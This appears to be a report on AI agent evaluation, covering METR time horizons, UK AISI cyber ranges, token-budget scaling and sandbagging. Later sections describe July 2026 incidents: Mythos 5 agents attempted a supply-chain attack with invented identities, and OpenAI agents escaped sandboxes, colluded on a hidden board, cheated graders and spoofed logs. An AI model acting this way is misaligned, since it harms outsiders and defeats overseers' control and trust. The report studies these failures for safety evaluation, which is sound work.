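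How long a task takes also depends on the person's familiarity with the work. METR's times are meant to represent a generally skilled programmer. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR understood that an expert in the particular field could often be much faster, by an estimated factor of up to ten. At that extreme, a task that METR counts as ten hours would take one hour for the person who normally does it.

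ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried to measure how much these problems matter. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact. The reanalysis added the uncertainty from small numbers of attempts, failed attempts and tasks that nobody completed, which widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because the people who finish a task tend to be the quicker ones, so averaging only their times makes the task look shorter than it is.

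A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would have a bigger effect, shifting horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applied to the new tasks, a horizon estimated at a 40-hour work week could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, as expected if the errors are similar for short and long tasks. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the ratio between two models stays the same. This is only a partial reply to Witkin, because a small or unusual sample undermines claims such as "this model can do 12 hours of work" much more than claims about the rate of growth.

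ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, and asks METR for the data to test this. More skilled people would finish sooner, so the long tasks would look shorter than they should. This would understate the horizons of the newest models relative to those of older ones, and the true growth would be faster than the published trend.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR's measure probably underestimates how quickly agents are approaching human performance, because it requires a 50% success rate at every task length even though people also fail more often on longer tasks. It favors a horizon relative to human performance, set at the task length where the success curves for people and agents cross. The figure in the title, more than 800,000 years, shows a weakness of this alternative. If the two curves fall at nearly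 the same rate, a slight change in either can move the crossing point enormously. The author also concedes that current horizon estimates depend heavily on the human baselines.

### A curve that isn't straight

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a spline, a smooth curve whose shape is fitted to the data. They found that difficulty for AI models hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises almost in a straight line outside this range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

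If the spline is right, agents' progress sped up after 2024 by more than the horizons alone suggest. The tenfold rise in horizon from GPT-4 to o1 took 21 months and lay mostly in the flat region, so it required a fairly small improvement in ability. The next 14 months, from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, brought an eighteenfold rise through the steep region. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates also predicted results left out of the fit better than METR's did. They recommend publishing horizons together with plots of the underlying relationship, especially as METR and others add longer tasks.

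A good fit to past results is little help in choosing between forecasts. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible growth models to the January data, and they matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. One participant in the discussion of *how to game the metr plot* notes that many curves other than the logistic also produce an exponential trend in horizons. That is a fair defence of the trend so far, but it doesn't help a forecaster decide whether the trend will continue.

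Supporters of the trend also point to other benchmarks on which horizons have grown in a similar way. In a reply published by Transformer, Witkin argues that these benchmarks are poor evidence because annotators guessed many of the task lengths, the tasks are unrealistic in the same ways, and AI companies tune their models for all of them. Agreement between benchmarks that share errors is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones. The best check would be to test agents on work that nobody designed as a benchmark.

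### Benchmark tasks and real research

METR's original paper lists systematic differences between its tasks and ordinary work, and Witkin quotes several. A program can score every task, which rules out many open-ended ones. The agent doesn't have to coordinate or compete with other agents. It seldom has to conserve a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. All these differences probably make the benchmark easier than real work of the same length, so a horizon is likely to overstate how much of that work an agent could do.

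OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates the share of real tasks from the company's own research that its agents completed unaided. Between March and October, the estimated share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take humans two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours.

METR's formula can turn these rates into rough horizons. Placing each group of tasks at its midpoint on the logarithmic scale gives the following:

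| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied β | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon of 2.2 hours is far below the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. Its growth rate is closer to METR's, with a doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon barely changed because the agents gained more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. These estimates are extrapolated from only two points per month, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data, so they are too uncertain to rely on heavily.

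Naam finds the same contrast with more of the company data and draws a harsher conclusion. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. He also estimates horizons from a general index of AI capability, using its past relationship with METR's results, and these are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Between June and October, he finds, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts.

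Some of this gap comes from whose working time is measured. If the company figures reflect how long a task takes the researchers who normally do it, and these experts are up to ten times faster than METR's generally skilled programmers, the remaining gap could be as small as three- or fourfold. Naam's comparison also relies on the 80% horizon, where the choice of curve matters most. And employees may give agents harder or vaguer tasks as the agents improve, which would hold down success rates even as capability rose. Still, a threefold gap is large for anyone who uses METR's chart to forecast when agents will do a researcher's job, and Naam is right that company records are better evidence on that question than a benchmark.

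OpenAI's figures also show that success varies with the type of task, which a measure based on length leaves out. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. A single horizon for "research" averages over these differences, so a manager deciding what to delegate would learn more from the success rates for each type of task.

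The horizon was designed to compare agents on well-defined tasks and to track their progress over time, and it does this reasonably well as long as the task set includes enough tasks that the agents fail. It was not designed to measure how much agents speed up research, which METR studies separately. One of its reports on this put the pace of development at Anthropic at very roughly twice that of earlier years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

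METR has also tried a measure called the expenditure horizon, which needs neither a pass mark nor a task length. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and the person above it. METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project whose volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to conclude that a 1% speedup takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

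Six AI models then worked on an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The human cost is very uncertain and this is only one project, but the contributors told METR that most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work. METR's time-horizon tasks involve little of this trial and error, because their designers have already decided what a solution looks like.

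## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which look for the most an agent can do

A time horizon describes how well an agent usually performs under one fixed set-up. A government preparing for attacks by AI agents also needs to know how far an agent could get with every advantage an attacker might give it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, uses its cyber ranges to test this.

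A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attack and defence. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), experts build the institute's ranges by arranging machines, services and weaknesses into a chain of steps. The agent starts with access to the network. Hacking puzzles like those in Intercode test one skill at a time, but a range also requires the agent to remember what it has found, decide where to go next and recover from dead ends.

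### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The agent has to reach a protected database and copy sensitive data from it, which takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The score is the number of steps completed, so the range could separate weaker agents from stronger ones before any reached the end.

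AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attacks in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported OpenAI's first result, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* updated the counts in May.

| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps, where reported |
|---|---|---|
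| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, as reported in April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | |
| GPT-5.5, as reported in May | 3 of 10 | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | |

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during its development. The newer Mythos checkpoint also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that range before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

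The difference between the two Mythos checkpoints on The Last Ones could be luck, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. The completions of Cooling Tower make it more likely that the improvement is real.

Even the lower rate is high for an attacker who can try again. At 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 83%. A run of 100 million tokens, the limit on this range, cost AISI roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, a model with a 30% success rate would cost less than $300 per complete attack on average.

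In July, AISI reported on two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Why the evaluators help the agent

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block them. If a refusal ends a run, the score mostly reflects the safeguard, not the model's skill, which an attacker could use after getting round the safeguard. Users can often remove the refusals from open-weight models. Evaluators looking for the upper limit therefore ask for a version without the filters, or work around them. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's shorter tasks, the evaluators tried again. OpenAI likewise notes in *Path to Astra* that it measured GPT-6 Astra's published cyber results with special access, not in the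 default configuration. Such results are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could get the model to do.

Evaluators supply tools for a similar reason. If an agent fails because it lacks a standard security program, an attacker could simply download the program. AISI's agents on The Last Ones had such programs, and in the Mythos tests the evaluators gave the model network access and explicitly told it to attack. These conditions also carry risks. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, agents in a test on AISI's ranges went beyond the test's permitted scope.

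All this work is elicitation, and it can only push the measured result towards the agent's limit. Let s(e) be the agent's success rate under a set-up e, which includes the prompt, tools, scaffold and token budget. The most the agent can do is the highest value of s(e) over all possible set-ups. Evaluators can try only a few of them, so

best measured success rate ≤ highest possible success rate

apart from chance and grading errors. The measured result is a lower bound, because the agent can do at least this well. An upper bound is a claim that the agent could not do better than some level, and it needs an argument that no other realistic set-up would help.

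A failed run is weak evidence for such a claim. Even with the set-up unchanged, an agent that fails ten times out of ten could have a success rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level. With a different set-up, it might do better still. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, but AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part. Within weeks, a newer checkpoint completed the range.

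Successes can mislead too. *The Capability Frontier* points out that taking the best of several noisy runs overestimates ability. Evaluators can guard against this by requiring an agent to solve a task more than once. They also have to rule out cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Success as a function of the token budget

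Evaluators can vary the budget more easily than any other part of the set-up. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a June study by AISI, covers seven benchmarks. The researchers ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five of them, using the same simple scaffold. For the other two, a set of 71 hacking puzzles and The Last Ones, they used earlier AISI results.

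The agents could revise and resubmit their answers. When the record of a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the model replaced the older parts with its own summary. The evaluators told the agent whether each answer was right in half the runs on the five main benchmarks, and only that its answer had been saved in the other half.

For pass-or-fail tasks, the researchers noted how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached a correct answer. The success rate at a budget of t tokens is then

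S(t) = (attempts that succeeded within t tokens) / (all attempts)

One long run therefore also gives a result for every smaller budget. Plotting S(t) against t shows whether success was still rising when the token budget ran out. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as level if its final slope was less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget tested | Average gain, in points | Models still improving at the end |
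|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Few |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| Terminal-Bench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |
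| AISI's hacking puzzles | – | 50 million | – | All ten |
| The Last Ones | – | 100 million | – | Three of five |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and FrontierMath contributed only 12 tasks. On The Last Ones, only the oldest and newest models levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early, while the newer Mythos checkpoint had completed most of the steps and had little left to gain.

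AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July summary of this work, reports a much larger gain for software tasks, about 25%. But it measures the gain from one million tokens, while the table measures from the upper end of other evaluators' budgets. Those budgets were already generous for software benchmarks, so most of the gain came before the table's starting point.

Models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking puzzles only with budgets above 10 million tokens, and some puzzles needed up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million. All of these tasks would have looked impossible under the joint exercise's limit of 2.5 million tokens, although doubling that limit hardly helped Model E. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March study with the security company Irregular, describes such early plateaus as typical of older models and finds that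 this began to change in late 2025.

Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25 points when the agent learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it didn't. Hackers usually have this kind of feedback, because an attempt to get into a system either works or fails. On HealthBench, a longer run barely helped, but splitting the same token budget among ten shorter attempts and counting the best one raised the average from 50% to 78%, so the models had not reached their limit when longer runs stopped helping.

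In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. At that rate, reaching 40% would take about 180 million tokens. High success rates are therefore expensive to measure. AISI's average run at the 50-million limit cost only about $10, but a reliable result needs many tasks and several attempts at each. AISI has since released a tool, described in *Optimal stopping*, that ends testing once the estimates are precise or stable enough.

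AISI and Irregular also suggest looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In the example above, if every run used its whole budget, a success would take 40 million tokens at the 2-million limit, 37 million at a 3-million limit and 167 million at the 50-million limit. The cost per success would be lowest at a limit of about 3 million tokens, where the model succeeds only 8% of the time. This budget might suit an attacker who wants to save money, but an evaluator who stopped there would miss most of what the model can do.

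Readers often cannot tell when an evaluator stopped a run. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources for these benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token limit. Time limits also affect comparisons with people. On PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, researchers scored about twice as well as the best agent, but joelbkr notes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that the researchers had four times as long. He grants that the difference may have been reasonable in 2025, when agents stopped improving after a few hours.

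### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI compared the human time for 289 software and hacking tasks with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each one. The relationship is roughly a power law,

T = c · h^α

where T is the number of tokens, h is the human time, c is a constant and α lies between about 0.7 and 1.0. If α is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times the tokens, and if it is 0.7, it needs five times as many. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first.

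AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These figures rise faster than the formula allows, and individual tasks differ greatly from them. For example, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's puzzles that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt, within 2.5 million tokens. The rule is useful for choosing a first token budget, but it is too imprecise to show that an agent failed only because it ran out of tokens.

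AISI's formula also explains only part of the growth in token use. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates agents that take on larger tasks from agents that spend more on the same task, relative to the human cost. The formula concerns larger tasks, but spending relative to the human cost matters more for judging whether an attack or a piece of honest work is affordable.

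According to AISI, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the best models' time horizon on hacking puzzles, at 80% success, from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set took 12 hours when AISI described it in May. The time horizon rose sevenfold while the budget rose twentyfold, so tokens were not the only limit on the agents' performance.

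AISI concludes that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also finds that the largest useful token budget has grown, but it finds no consistent trend in the gain per token. The results of McFadyen and colleagues suggest that whether newer models gain more depends on the type of task. Newer models improved faster with added tokens on hacking puzzles, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but the other benchmarks showed little or no such trend.

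### When the budget changes the ranking

Suppose Model A solves 30% of a set of tasks with one million tokens and gains 3 percentage points each time the token budget doubles. Model B starts at 20% and gains 6 points per doubling. After d doublings, their success rates are (30 + 3d)% and (20 + 6d)%.

| Token budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 20% |
| 2.5 million | 34% | 28% |
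| 10 million | 40% | 40% |
| 50 million | 47% | 54% |

The lines cross after 3⅓ doublings, at about 10 million tokens. An evaluator with a limit of 2.5 million tokens would correctly find Model A the stronger hacker at that limit, and one with a limit of 50 million would correctly find Model B stronger. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50%, only the test with the larger limit would trigger them.

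Something similar happened on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh, but then stalled, while Opus 4.6 went on to average 16 steps. On AISI's shorter tasks, the two performed about equally well. The choice of token budget matters less when models' curves have the same shape, but evaluators can't know the shape until they have done the longer runs.

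### Agents that fail on purpose

The argument so far depends on the agent trying to succeed. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, perhaps because a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. Sandbagging undermines upper bounds, because extra tools and tokens cannot draw out an ability that the agent is hiding. Lower bounds still hold, since an agent that completes a range has shown that it can.

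A model that covertly stops trying can also undermine the best ordinary evidence of a limit, which is a performance curve that has levelled off. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more tokens still let a model complete harder tasks. If a model stops trying at step 15, its curve levels off there at any budget, just as it would if the model were unable to go further.

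Evaluators can look for signs of this in the transcripts. An agent might give up with most of its budget unused, ignore a useful discovery it has just written down or remark that it is being tested. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that the institute reads transcripts to guard against problems that would undermine its claims about capability. Reading transcripts works less well if the agent does not write down its reasons.

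Another check is to compare results across tasks. An agent that solves hard problems but fails easy ones that need the same skill may be holding back, though a careful agent could avoid detection by imitating a consistently weaker model. Evaluators with enough access can also train the model briefly on correct solutions. If a handful of examples improves performance sharply, the model probably had the ability already. If performance doesn't improve, the training may have been too weak to stop the model from holding back.

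In December 2025, AISI published a trial of ten detection methods in an auditing game, in which investigators try to work out which models are hiding something. Real cases are harder to judge because nobody can tell the investigators afterwards whether they were right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures in its tests of the model's behaviour does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider the model's possible awareness of being evaluated and the limits of monitoring.

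Underperformance is currently a smaller worry for the strongest hacking agents, because they complete the ranges and nobody is claiming that they can't. It matters more for an agent that scores just below a level of concern, and for any developer who wants to release a model on the grounds that it lacks a dangerous ability.

### What the ranges leave out

Both the elicitation and the network favour the agent. The ranges have no security staff monitoring them and little of the defensive software that a well-run company would use. The agent is not penalised for setting off alarms, and it starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

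A result on The Last Ones is thus a lower bound on what an agent can do on that range, but not on what it could do against a bank. A small budget understates the agent's ability, while an undefended network overstates how dangerous its attacks would be elsewhere, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Later evidence suggests that defences still make a difference. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (Irregular, September 2026) found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in various targets, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. The model scored 52% on evasion, a skill that a range without defenders doesn't measure, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

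AISI is developing ranges with active defences. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) proposes using AI agents as defenders that monitor the network, strengthen it and respond during an attack. Its attacking agent had taken over every undefended network in a set of professional and military exercises. Better models would improve both attackers and defenders, so such a range should stay difficult for longer. However, an attacker's score would also depend on the defender's ability, so evaluators would have to keep using the same defender to compare attackers over time.

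## The July 2026 test incidents and tests of what agents do unasked

In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber test under its usual permissive conditions, and some of the agents attacked people unconnected to the test. The test was meant to measure capability, but it also gave some evidence of propensity, because the agents had the means to leave the task and nothing in the set-up stopped them. In a sealed container, the same agents would probably only have scored badly.

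AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the exercise compared an existing cyber range with a new one. Seven models made 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software that other people will install. It proposed a change to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer, who approves changes, to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

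### How the design allowed it

AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the agents' persistence and partly to its own design choices. It had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the companies' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved.

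The instructions didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, nor did they limit what the agents could do online. AISI had thought such limits unnecessary for models trained to behave well. Leaving them out lets a test show what an agent takes for granted, but makes borderline cases harder to judge. The supply-chain attack was clearly out of bounds, since no reasonable reading of a hacking exercise includes deceiving a stranger.

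In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its scope. This was the same kind of mistake as the wrong file name in Intercode's Task 79, with much worse consequences. Faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation, because some agents also went out of bounds when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

Nobody was monitoring the runs live. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic from a test machine on the morning of 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. General network security had detected the agent's use of an anonymity service, so an agent using an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

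An evaluator cannot tell from the 122 runs how much each of these faults contributed. To find out, they would have to repeat the test, correcting one fault at a time. AISI later did this for the missing limits in a simulation.

### Nine runs in 43 and one in 35

Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs with such actions were Mythos 5's. That is 9 of 43 runs (21%) for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 10–36% for Mythos 5 and 0.1–15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting actions instead of runs would exaggerate the difference, because an agent pursuing one plan can take many actions.

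A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time if the runs were independent and the two models equally inclined to misbehave, but some of the runs were linked. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and materials, which later agents found and used. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

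Suppose, for illustration, that five of the nine Mythos 5 agents went out of bounds only because they found what an earlier agent had left behind. Then only 4 of the 43 agents would have done so on their own initiative, and a split as uneven as 4 to 1 would occur by chance about 37% of the time. An agent that joins another's misconduct is still a hazard, but the 21% figure combines the chance that an agent starts misconduct with the chance that it joins in. To measure these separately, evaluators would have to keep each agent from finding anything another has left behind, including on public websites.

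### Replaying the decision

Investigators can avoid linked runs by starting many separate runs from the same point in a transcript, as Anthropic did with the supply-chain attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays and three other models did so in 0–13%. Repeating the runs makes the difference between models harder to dismiss as luck. But the 83% is not a general rate of misconduct, because the replays start after the original agent had run into difficulty and found its target.

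During the incident, the Mythos 5 agent had described the people it was targeting as characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's own replays, which tested whether this was simply a mistake. If it was, better information should have stopped the agent.

The researchers started from the point where the agent was about to submit the harmful code. They added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, placing it in the summary that replaces the older parts of a long transcript. Then they let the agent continue while another model simulated its tools, so that nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, they asked the agent's model whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope.

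After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that it would. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. It usually stopped only when they added a section explicitly forbidding the attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred from the project's instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect it comes from training that favours completing tasks, but their evidence for that cause is indirect.

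A direct question makes a model consider harm, which it may not do in the middle of a task, so the experiment does not show that Mythos 5 knew it was harming someone and did it anyway. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The wording of the question also mattered. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. When they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, three of them still showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour.

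### The Hugging Face incident

Earlier in July, agents in a cyber test at OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Unlike AISI's agents, these started without internet access. According to OpenAI, they were running with reduced safeguards when they exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered other organisations' systems.

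At first the agents seemed to be trying to steal benchmark answers. The Indian Express, citing OpenAI's early account, reported that they had retrieved the answers from Hugging Face. OpenAI then let outside investigators work on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents coordinating the attack over several days through an unsanctioned message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked.

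Greenblatt adds in his summary that the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the test, ExploitGym, within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheating. Protecting the answers better would not have removed this motive, since the agents already had a substitute for real solutions. They lacked knowledge of the grader, so evaluators also need to keep its code and records out of the agents' reach.

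The agents also tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Transcripts therefore have to come from a system that the agents cannot reach. Each of the 1,200 agents had its own sandbox, but they shared a message board, so their runs were no more independent than the linked ones at AISI.

### What changed by October

AISI announced finer controls on network access, live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the test's scope, and extra checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. The institute also searched old tests for similar behaviour and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by early August, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

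On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Later that month, Järviniemi and colleagues described hardened test infrastructure and monitoring during evaluations. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that AISI had also decided to run future evaluations without internet access.

*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, by Mathur, reports another set-up error in a later test on Zero Energy, a new and harder range. A misconfiguration gave two OpenAI models more access to the simulated network than AISI had intended. Internet access was off this time, so the error affected the interpretation of the results but put no outsiders at risk. Evaluators will keep making such mistakes, and the best protection is containment that works even when the rest of the set-up is wrong.

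Cutting off the internet makes a capability test less like a real attack. Evaluators can copy common tools into the range beforehand, but they cannot predict everything an agent will try to use.

Monitoring has a different weakness, which is that a model's faulty reasoning can make its conduct look acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident at Anthropic in which the company's monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct for this reason. Anthropic was more confident about the AISI case and said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. A simple rule that blocks any connection to an address outside the range would not depend on how the agent explains its actions.

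### A test designed for propensity

AISI then turned the incident into a test. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 100 scenarios for *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. In each, the agent faces a hard hacking challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and someone seems to have left internet access on. The instructions list the parts of the network that the agent may attack.

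Everything the agent encounters is simulated. A second model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, writes the output of every command and plays the websites and their users. If the agent notices a mistake, the second model can go back and correct it. The researchers ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns and the cyber classifiers off. Model graders recorded how far each agent went, from researching an outsider to trying to deliver harmful code, and the researchers checked the graders against their own judgement.

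Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates for the last stage as 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. In October, Järviniemi and colleagues published results for eight models, along with the main reasons the models gave in their written reasoning for not going through with an attack.

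| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

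Mythos 5 again went out of bounds far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, this time in runs that could not influence each other. The reasons matter as much as the rates, since Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw no workable way to attack, much like the clumsy agents in the international fraud tests.

The 29.2% is not an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra would do this in ordinary use, because the model that wrote the scenarios had guidance on which situations were likely to bring out the behaviour, and OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked much of it. The comparison between models is more useful, though it may also depend on the scenarios. OpenAI concluded from its own tests that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both results can be right, because a model that is more careful in most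 situations may still be less careful when there seems to be only one way to complete a hard task.

Stating explicit limits also sharply reduced attacks in the simulation. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had most often gone out of bounds in early testing, and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Completed attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Part of the original rate therefore reflects how the model filled a gap in its instructions. The remaining 8% is more worrying, because those agents carried out attacks despite an explicit limit.

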